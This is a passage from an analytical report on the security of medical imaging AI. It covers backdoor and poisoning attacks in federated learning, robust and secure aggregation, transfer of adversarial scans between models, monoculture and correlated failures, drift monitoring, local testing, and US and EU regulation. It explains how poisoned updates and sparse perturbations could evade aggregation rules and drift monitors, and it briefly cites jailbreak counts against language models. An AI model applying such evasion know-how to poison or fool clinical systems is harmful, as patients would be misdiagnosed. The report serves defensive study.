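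Backdoors also look weaker under realistic conditions. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) found that attacks that seemed almost universally strong in idealised tests became unstable when the server chose clients at random and the clients' data differed. They also tended to reduce the model's accuracy more. Some attacks still had high success rates with little loss of accuracy, including one on Texas100, a collection of hospital records. Hospitals usually take part in every round, so random selection would not protect them. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than sending backdoored updates over many rounds, as Coduri's clients did.

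Tests of defences are often too easy as well. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers and found that about 30% used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is naturally hard to poison, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

### Robust averages and unusual scanners

A server can replace the mean with a rule that gives extreme updates less influence. Suppose five hospitals return values of 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 1.40 for one weight. The mean is 0.60, but the median is 0.41, as is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. Both of these rules treat each weight separately, whereas Krum, a distance filter, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum repeats the selection to choose several updates, then averages them.

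Now suppose the fifth hospital is honest but has an unusual scanner, and it submits a value of 0.70. The median is still 0.41, so the server ignores the only update that could have adapted the model to that scanner, and the model may then work worst at that hospital. A looser limit would let the hospital influence the model, but it would let an attacker influence it just as much.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues, writing about federated learning in general, argue that the server has to accept unusual updates because the purpose is to learn from clients whose data differ. This variety makes a malicious update easier to hide. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, a paper on e-health, also warns that differences between clients make malicious behaviour harder to detect.

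The loss of accuracy depends on the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and a limit on update size all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum presumably did worst because it discards every update but one. This also makes it risky under attack, since a malicious update that passes the filter becomes the whole result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack more effective.

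The best medical test used scans from different hospitals and scanners. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn brain MRIs into synthetic CTs for planning radiotherapy. They used four centres with a total of 79 patients for training and a fifth centre only for testing. They replaced part or all of one centre's training images with random noise. The table gives the average error at the fifth centre in Hounsfield units.

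| Poisoned centre | Patients | Mean, all noise | Median, all noise | Mean, 10% noise | Median, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 107 | 109 | 107 | 109 |
| A | 15 | 192 | 115 | 111 | 111 |
| B | 14 | 223 | 111 | 104 | 108 |
| C | 21 | 624 | 124 | 119 | 109 |
| D | 29 | 787 | 131 | 121 | 109 |

With plain averaging, a single poisoned centre could ruin the model, and centres with the most patients did the most damage. This contradicts the claim that poisoned data is harmless among organisations, at least for a federation of four. Pure noise is an extreme case, though, and anyone who looked at the centre's images would notice it.

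The median prevented most of the damage. It also did little harm to accuracy when nobody attacked, even though the centres had different scanners. The error at centre D rose from 69 to 74 units, and at centre B it fell from 119 to 109. With so few patients, either change could be chance, but there is no sign here that the median made the model much less accurate for an unusual hospital.

Raggio and colleagues warn that 10% noise may be impossible to distinguish from natural differences between scanners, so an attacker could degrade the model unnoticed. The table only partly supports this. The median kept the error at the fifth centre within about two units of normal, so even if the noise escaped detection, it did little harm there. They didn't try a backdoor designed to resemble a scanner difference, which would be a harder test.

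The federation was too small for Krum. In its usual form, Krum needs at least $2m+3$ clients to tolerate $m$ malicious ones, so tolerating even one attacker requires at least five hospitals.

### What secure aggregation hides

Inspecting updates also conflicts with privacy, because an update can reveal whose scans a hospital used even though the scans never leave the hospital. Raggio and colleagues simulated a server that already had a patient's images and tried to determine whether a particular centre had trained on them. The attack achieved an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99.

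Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on secret random numbers, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together. In the experiment, AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.56 at three centres and to 0.23 at the fourth, while the synthetic CTs stayed about as accurate. Raggio and colleagues call these values near-random, but 0.23 is not so close to 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. A server operator who knew to reverse the ranking would get 0.77, although with only 15 patients at that centre the result may be due to chance.

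The masks also hide an attacker's update. The server sees only the total, so it can't compute a median, measure the length of an update, or trace a bad total to a hospital. It could ask each client to limit its own update before masking it, but a malicious client would ignore the request. The standard versions of secure aggregation and the median therefore don't work together. Raggio and colleagues describe the two as complementary, but tested each separately.

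The hospitals can still test the combined model on scans they trust. This would expose a collapsed model like the one with 19% accuracy, but it would miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. A small group of hospitals must therefore choose between letting a trusted server see every update, which puts patients' privacy at risk, and hiding the updates from the server, which means relying more on each member's honesty and security.

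## Whether differences between sites protect them

Hospitals have good reasons to make their imaging systems alike. A common preprocessing pipeline keeps a lung model from receiving images in a soft-tissue window, training a model to ignore the scanner makes its scores more consistent, and starting from public pretrained weights often makes a model more accurate. But the more two hospitals' models have in common, the more likely a perturbation computed on one is to fool the other. Some researchers therefore advise hospitals to deliberately keep their systems different.

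### The advice to be unusual

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers of security-critical systems use customised architectures instead of popular ones, random starting weights instead of pretrained ones, and fewer public training images. They recommend these changes only alongside explicit defences, and only if they don't make the system much less accurate.

That condition excludes many cases. In their tests with small training sets, the eye model was of little use without pretraining. The lymph-node model did slightly better without it, with an ordinary AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.79 and an AUC under attack of 0.78 instead of 0.73. Skipping pretraining therefore reduces performance least where the added protection is least needed.

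Darzi and colleagues similarly argue that standard preprocessing pipelines make hospitals' data more alike, and that attacks transfer better between models trained on similar data. They recommend that federated networks use diverse data and not enforce a uniform pipeline, though they warn that diverse data may make the joint model less accurate or keep its training from converging. They did not test this advice. Under plain federated averaging, every client gets the same weights whatever its pipeline, so an attacker only has to account for differences in preprocessing. The face-recognition experiments showed that an attacker can do this by computing a perturbation over a random mixture of pipelines.

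Variety between sites also makes models less accurate for ordinary patients. If a hospital's pipeline differs from the one used in training, the model receives every scan in a slightly wrong form, even when nobody is attacking it. Training on the variants reduces this loss of accuracy, as the resizing tests on photographs showed. A hospital could also pick a resizing method at random for each scan, but an attacker who knew the list could design a perturbation to work against every method on it.

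### Keeping the design secret

Bortsova and colleagues also advise developers not to publish a system's architecture, starting weights or much detail about its training data. They make an exception for the methods and data used to evaluate the system, because keeping those secret would make it harder to ensure that the system is safe.

Secrecy of this kind would make it harder for an outsider to build a good surrogate. It would not stop a federated client, who already holds the weights, and would do little to stop a persistent customer who can query the product. It also lasts only until somebody leaks the model. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) studies how a developer could then replace the leaked model with a version designed to resist attacks computed on all the earlier ones. A hospital would have to check its cut-offs again after each replacement.

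Bortsova and colleagues would withhold, among other details, the scanning protocols used for the training images. A hospital needs those protocols to judge whether its own scanners are similar enough. The developer could disclose them to customers under contract without publishing them online, but then any customer's staff could leak or misuse them.

### When many institutions depend on one system

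Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. Under some conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own judgement. This happens because the firm that chooses second takes the next candidate from the same flawed list, whereas a separate ranking might have corrected some of the list's mistakes.

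Hospitals don't compete for diagnoses in this way, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. The closest equivalent is a second opinion, which adds little if the second hospital runs the same model on the same scan.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether sharing components makes systems fail the same people. They divided the rate at which all the systems failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, unrelated failures would overlap for 1% of people, so an actual overlap of 5% gives a ratio of 5. On fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. Failures coincided more when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of the model than when they retrained the whole model.

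Commercial products also tend to fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three products for each of three tasks involving speech, text or faces. On one set of spoken digits, the products had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were unrelated. The paper also compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images. The models' errors coincided more than chance would predict, and the dermatologists' coincided even more.

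Part of the reason is that some cases are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that a baseline that ignores difficulty will count shared errors on these cases as evidence that the models are too similar. Toups and colleagues estimated that difficulty alone could explain their results only if about a quarter of the examples were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. The explanation matters because buying a different model won't help a hospital with cases that are hard for every model.

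The best medical evidence comes from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*. They used 11 public encoders to outline polyps, parts of the heart and eye, and brain tumours, training only a small final layer on each. They counted an outline as a failure if its score fell in roughly the worst third for that task. For groups of $M$ models whose failures had an average correlation of $\rho$, they calculated an effective size:

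$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

A group of four models has an effective size of four if their failures are unrelated and one if they always fail together. The average effective size for groups of four different encoders ranged from 1.56 for polyps to 2.92 for the optic disc. The polyp figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Fully retraining the encoders did not reliably help. For the optic cup, a hollow within the disc, it lowered the effective size from 2.42 to between 1.65 and 1.75. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that more accurate language models make similar mistakes. A hospital network that buys four different products may therefore get much less variety than it expects.

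Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whichever algorithms the firms use. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

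This reply doesn't work for medicine, because the number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms hired everyone above a set score, more people would find work when the algorithms differed. A nodule detector uses a set score, so a second, different detector could catch a nodule that the first one missed, if someone ran it. Their argument that faults may be easier to find and fix when everyone uses one system applies better to hospitals.

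### Tests of deliberate variety

Models that fail on the same ordinary scans are not necessarily vulnerable to the same attacks. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many different altered inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of models. They began with three groups of handwritten-digit classifiers. Models in the first group differed only in their random starting weights, those in the second also differed in their training, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. When the alterations were limited to a small size, an attacker needed substantially more of them to fool the third group than either of the others. The third group was also the most accurate, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% for the first, probably because it included convolutional networks.

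Training the models on the outputs of a single model removed some of this protection. The researchers trained 20 of the varied classifiers further on images labelled by one network. It then took fewer attacks to fool 85% of the group, even though the individual models were about as hard to fool as before. The same thing happened with eight language models from five developers. An attacker needed an average of 5.4 different attacks to make all eight give harmful answers before they were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, another language model, and only 4.1 afterwards.

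Medical developers also sometimes train one model on labels produced by another. Choi and colleagues tested three models for outlining abdominal organs, drawn from two systems, MRSegmentator and TotalSegmentator. The three models had an effective size of only 1.07 on CT. TotalSegmentator had helped to produce some of MRSegmentator's training labels, but the systems also have closely related designs, so the labels may not be the only cause of the low figure.

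This could be a problem for federated networks that want a different architecture at each hospital. *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration* (2023) describes methods in which clients learn from one another's predictions on public data instead of averaging their weights. Each client can then choose its own architecture, but the server doesn't get a competitive model. Learning from shared predictions is also similar to learning from a common teacher, so it might reduce some of the variety between the models.

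Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2021) tested giving each customer a different model in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*. Their attacker buys one copy of a traffic-sign classifier and queries it to find altered images that fool it. When the seller trained each copy separately from a different random start, attacks found on one copy worked on another 6.5% of the time. The seller could lower this to 0.5%, while keeping accuracy high, by adding a component to each copy that creates decoy weak points unique to that copy. The decoys attract the attacker's search, so the images it finds rarely fool other copies.

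These rates are low partly because the attack looks for the smallest change that crosses one copy's decision boundary, so a slightly different boundary is often enough to stop it. An attacker who has a model's weights can push the image well past the boundary. In experiments by Li and colleagues, most such attacks transferred between separately trained photograph classifiers. Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers can't read the weights. A buyer who could read them might be able to remove the decoys and attack the original classifier that all the copies share. The defence also weakened gradually as more buyers combined their copies.

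In *What's in the box?!*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) instead trained a set of photograph classifiers together so that attacks on one would rarely work on the others. Attacks transferred much less often than with an earlier method for making models diverse, and accuracy on ordinary images held up. According to Zhang and colleagues, the set contained six models, and the computation needed for this kind of training grows with the square of the number of models. Six would be enough for many hospital federations, though too few for a carmaker. However, someone would probably have to train all six in one place, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

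Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining varied algorithms into one ensemble that everyone uses. They show that this can be at least as accurate as using the algorithms separately, though they aren't sure it is practical. The ensemble might well reduce a hospital's ordinary errors, but it wouldn't stop an insider, who would have every member and could compute one perturbation against them all. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes a further trade-off: making the members more diverse can make the ensemble less accurate on attacked images.

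### A worked comparison

Suppose an attacker sends the same altered scan to ten hospitals, which either share one model or each use a different one. All figures in this example are assumed. An outsider's perturbation has a 40% chance of fooling any given model. An insider's perturbation always fools the insider's own model and has a 40% chance of fooling each different one. In the last column, the models react identically half the time and independently otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.5, similar to the one for ordinary failures on polyps.

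| | One shared model | Ten unrelated models | Ten related models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider: average number of sites fooled | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Outsider: chance of fooling all ten | 40% | 0.01% | 20% |
| Outsider: chance of fooling at least one | 40% | 99.4% | 70% |
| Insider: average number of sites fooled | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Insider: chance of fooling all ten | 100% | 0.03% | 20% |
| Everyday errors per 100,000 scans | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

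The average number of hospitals that an outsider fools is the same whether or not their models vary. Variety makes the outsider much less likely to fool every hospital at once, but almost certain to fool at least one. A saboteur would therefore prefer the hospitals to share a model, while a fraudster who needs only one insurer to pay would prefer the insurers to use different ones.

Variety prevents an average of 5.4 wrong readings per altered scan sent by an insider. If the ten hospitals together read 100,000 scans a year, variety also causes 1,000 extra everyday errors a year. It would then reduce total errors only if the insider sent more than about 185 altered scans a year to all ten hospitals. If variety caused only 100 extra errors, the break-even point would be about 19 scans. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, although an attacker would probably choose scans where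 a mistake does the most damage.

The table also leaves out an everyday benefit of using different models. If a second hospital rereads scans with the same model, it will repeat the first hospital's mistakes, so 5% of patients will get two wrong answers. That share would be about 3.2% with related models and about 0.4% with unrelated ones.

Whether differences between sites are worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how much they reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning a shared model on local scans, or buying a second model from another vendor, might give some protection with little loss of accuracy. An undocumented difference in preprocessing is a worse choice, because it can reduce accuracy on every scan and an attacker who can query the system can soon identify it.

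## Testing and regulating a model at each new site

A hospital can't tell whether a shared or an unusual system makes a model less accurate until it has tested the model on its own scans. Radiologists call this local acceptance testing. The American College of Radiology's council approved its first formal advice on the subject in 2026, written with the imaging-informatics society SIIM. The text prepared for the vote, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, advises hospitals to agree on acceptable performance beforehand and to test the AI on scans from a variety of scanner makes, models and protocols. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, recommends first testing the model offline on the hospital's own data, then running a limited trial before full use.

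### How many scans a test needs

Suppose a hospital collects 100 scans that show a collapsed lung, and the model flags 90 of them. Its true sensitivity could still be noticeably higher or lower than 90%. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed sensitivity (0.90), $n$ is the number of diseased cases (100), and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the model might miss anywhere from one diseased case in 18 to one in six. If the model flagged 360 of 400 diseased cases, the interval would narrow to between 87% and 93%.

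Results for each scanner are much less certain. If the 100 cases were split equally among five scanners and the model flagged 18 of 20 on one of them, the interval for that scanner would run from 70% to 97%. A small hospital could pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same type of scanner.

A hospital could also reconstruct the same raw CT data with two filters. Suppose the model flags 90 of 100 diseased patients with one filter and 80 with the other, and the only changes are ten patients it misses with the second. If the filter made no difference, all ten changes would go the same way about once in 500 tries. The same totals from two different groups of patients would be much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 20 tries.

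If 1% of patients have the disease, finding 100 cases means going through about 10,000 scans, so hospitals usually collect known cases instead. That works for measuring sensitivity, but it distorts the alarm rate and calibration because far too many patients in the sample have the disease. To measure these, the hospital needs a second sample of consecutive patients. The alarm rate requires no labels. To check calibration where it matters most, the hospital can label only the scans that score close to the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.30, about 30% of patients who score between 0.25 and 0.35 should have the disease. If only 10% do, the hospital probably needs a different cut-off.

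### Testing with altered scans

A hospital can also test a copy of the model on deliberately altered scans, away from the systems that staff use for patients. The scans should enter the real pipeline as DICOM files, and the attack should take that pipeline into account, as a competent attacker would. Testers should craft the alterations using the surrogate model an attacker would most likely have. This would be a model built on the same encoder if the product uses a public one, or a client's own copy if the model is federated.

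The test should count only scans that the model got right before the attack, and it should include shuffled perturbations to separate the attack's effect from that of ordinary noise. It should also run the attack for enough steps to use its full perturbation budget. Several published experiments omit at least one of these measures.

Passing such a test shows only how well the model resists the attack that was tested. If that attack fails on all 100 scans, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3%, but an attacker can keep trying other methods until one works.

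Few hospitals have the staff for this, and most don't have the model's weights, so it makes more sense for the manufacturer to compute and supply the altered files. The result is also fairly predictable, since an undefended network nearly always fails a white-box test. Hospitals differ much more in how easily an altered file can reach the model. A hospital would probably learn more by sending its test archive a harmless scan from an unauthorised computer, or a scan with a broken signature, and checking whether the model processes it.

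### What a drift monitor can detect

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a model's inputs or performance after installation. The simplest way to monitor for it is to count the scans the model flags. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans a week and normally flags 10% of them. The weekly count will vary by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}$, or about 9.5. A common rule is to investigate any count more than three standard deviations from the expected 100, here below 72 or above 128.

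| What happens in one week | Expected alarms | Standard deviations from normal |
|---|---|---|
| An update triples the alarm rate on every scanner | 300 instead of 100 | 21 |
| An update triples it on one scanner that makes 50 scans | 110 instead of 100 | 1.1 |
| The same change, counting only that scanner | 15 instead of 5 | 4.7 |
| An attacker hides disease on five scans | 95 instead of 100 | 0.5 |

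The tripling is realistic, because a software upgrade roughly tripled the recall rate in the British mammography study by de Vries and colleagues. The monitor would detect it easily if it affected every scanner, but if it affected only one, the hospital would have to count that scanner's alarms separately. Slow changes take longer to find. A rise from 10% to 11% would typically take about 8,100 scans, or eight weeks, to reach three standard deviations.

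The monitor would almost certainly miss the attacker. An accident usually changes every scan from a machine in the same way, so the effects add up, but an attacker can choose to alter just a few. Monitors that track the images themselves have the same weakness. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most 0.02 in five of a week's 1,000 scans, the week's average brightness changes by at most 0.0001. A backdoor whose trigger rarely appears is just as hard to find this way.

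Comparing each result with the radiologist's report gives a better chance of detecting tampering, because a single disagreement can prompt a closer look. But if the two normally disagree on 5% of scans, five attacked scans in 1,000 would be hidden among about 50 ordinary disagreements. Staff would need the original file or a digital signature to tell which disagreements came from tampering.

### Updates, records and the off switch

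After a software update, the hospital can rerun its reference files and a stored set of local scans, then compare the new scores with the old ones. This comparison can show the effects of changes to the model and the preprocessing, but not of a scanner upgrade, because the stored scans predate it. To test the model after a scanner upgrade, the hospital needs new scans, and it might have to check alarms by hand until it has collected enough scans.

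A record of versions makes a sudden change much easier to explain. The college asks for an inventory with each product's version, test results and monitoring data, and asks manufacturers to warn customers before they install a new version. It would also be sensible to record the cut-off, the preprocessing libraries and the scanner's software version.

A manufacturer can change a model without a new application to the FDA if the agency has already authorised a plan describing the change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on these plans. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the guidance had gained a section on version control.

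The college also wants each hospital to decide in advance who can take a product offline, and to train staff to work without it. Switching off a product that reorders the worklist should restore the normal order without leaving scans stuck in a queue. Keeping the previous version available would let the hospital undo a bad update.

### A national registry

The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares a hospital's results with those of similar hospitals and with national benchmarks. According to the college's *Assess-AI* page, the registry also tracks imaging equipment, protocols and software versions, so it could help link a change in performance to a new scanner. It covers uses such as detecting brain bleeds and collapsed lungs. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems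 were fully live on the registry and dozens more were joining.

Nobody could relabel every scan by hand, so language models extract the findings from radiologists' reports, and the registry compares the imaging product's results with them. On its support page, the American College of Radiology calls these labels "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models can hallucinate or be overconfident. *A Multi-Agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the same general approach to evaluate an AI triage tool. A group of open-source language models gave more consistent and reliable labels than a single one, and the top three did about as well as all nine.

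That finding concerns the method of monitoring, not imaging products. The American College of Radiology (2026) announcement describes what the registry collects but gives no results on how well the products perform or how often a new scanner caused problems.

The registry's design also limits which attacks it can reveal. A perturbation that fools only the software would make its output disagree with the radiologist's report. But a tumour painted into the scan might fool the radiologist too, and the registry would then count the case as a success. Even without an attack, agreement can be misleading if radiologists see the model's answer before they write their reports.

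### What the official texts require

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) covers devices that contain AI. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires applications to market a "cyber device", broadly one with software that can connect to the internet, to include a plan for handling security flaws found after release. The guidance recommends that manufacturers test devices with malformed and unexpected inputs, have people try to break in, and repeat security tests after release, for example every year.

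Tests with malformed inputs could miss a model's vulnerability to perturbed scans, because those scans are valid files. A more relevant recommendation is that manufacturers describe how a device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once. A manufacturer that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals would have good reason to consider transferred perturbations in that description.

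The guidance recommends that manufacturers consider the range of places where customers will use the device and control the risks for the worst case, such as the least secure network they expect. It doesn't call for a security test at each hospital.

The FDA's other main text, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), deals with AI directly but is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the draft names poisoning, evasion and model theft as threats, along with deliberate manipulation that causes a model's performance to drift.

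MedTech Dive reports that the draft recommends that developers plan how to monitor performance after release and describe how they made sure that results apply across clinical sites. A developer could meet the second recommendation by testing the model at a good sample of hospitals rather than at every one.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It covers accidental faults in the system or its surroundings and requires measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. Article 15 addresses attacks more explicitly than the other legal texts, but it sets no perturbation budget or pass mark and doesn't require a test at every hospital.

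Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. That could also change under a separate proposal, described in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), to make the EU's medical-device rules the primary framework for these products. Those rules already require manufacturers to manage information-security risks, though they don't mention adversarial images.

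*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US standards institute NIST publishes as AI 100-2, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It defines terms for attacks such as evasion and poisoning, and for possible defences, so that future standards can use the same language. It imposes no duties and doesn't require testing at any site, but a hospital could use its terms in a contract. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* cites a more specific document, AAMI CR515:2025, which helps manufacturers of machine-learning devices work out who might attack them and how.

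The college's advice on local acceptance testing is the closest thing to a rule for every site, but it is voluntary and concerns ordinary performance. It recommends security controls such as encryption and restricted access, but not tests with adversarial images. The advice may become slightly firmer, because the college expects to approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027, according to a conference report, AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

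### Who is responsible

The manufacturer is responsible for designing the product, testing its security before sale and updating it. The hospital controls its network, scanners and archive. Under the college's text, hospitals and the doctors who use a product are also responsible and liable for the resulting care. The FDA calls cybersecurity a "shared responsibility" among manufacturers, hospitals and others, which is reasonable but doesn't specify who should have noticed a particular fault.

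Responsibility for a preprocessing failure can be hard to assign. A manufacturer may have tested its model thoroughly, while a separate company runs the platform that forwards the images. If that company changes a decoder and the model starts to miss nodules, each party can plausibly claim that its own part worked. A contract could prevent much of this dispute by naming who must test the whole chain after any change and who must tell the others.

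Fine-tuning a model on local scans can also shift legal responsibility to the hospital, because under the AI Act a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on its provider's legal duties. In the United States, the rules for models that academic hospitals build for themselves are less settled. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework that would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

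The biggest gap is in federated learning. A company or network that applies to sell a jointly trained model in the United States takes on the applicant's duties. But if hospitals train a model only for their own use, there may be no applicant, and the coordinator may see itself as merely running a server. None of the official texts described here clearly assigns responsibility for checking the updates each hospital sends or for withdrawing a poisoned model from every hospital.

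The members would have to settle this among themselves before training starts, including who pays for an investigation and who can order all ten hospitals to switch off the model. Even with a good agreement, they might not be able to identify the culprit if they had used secure aggregation.
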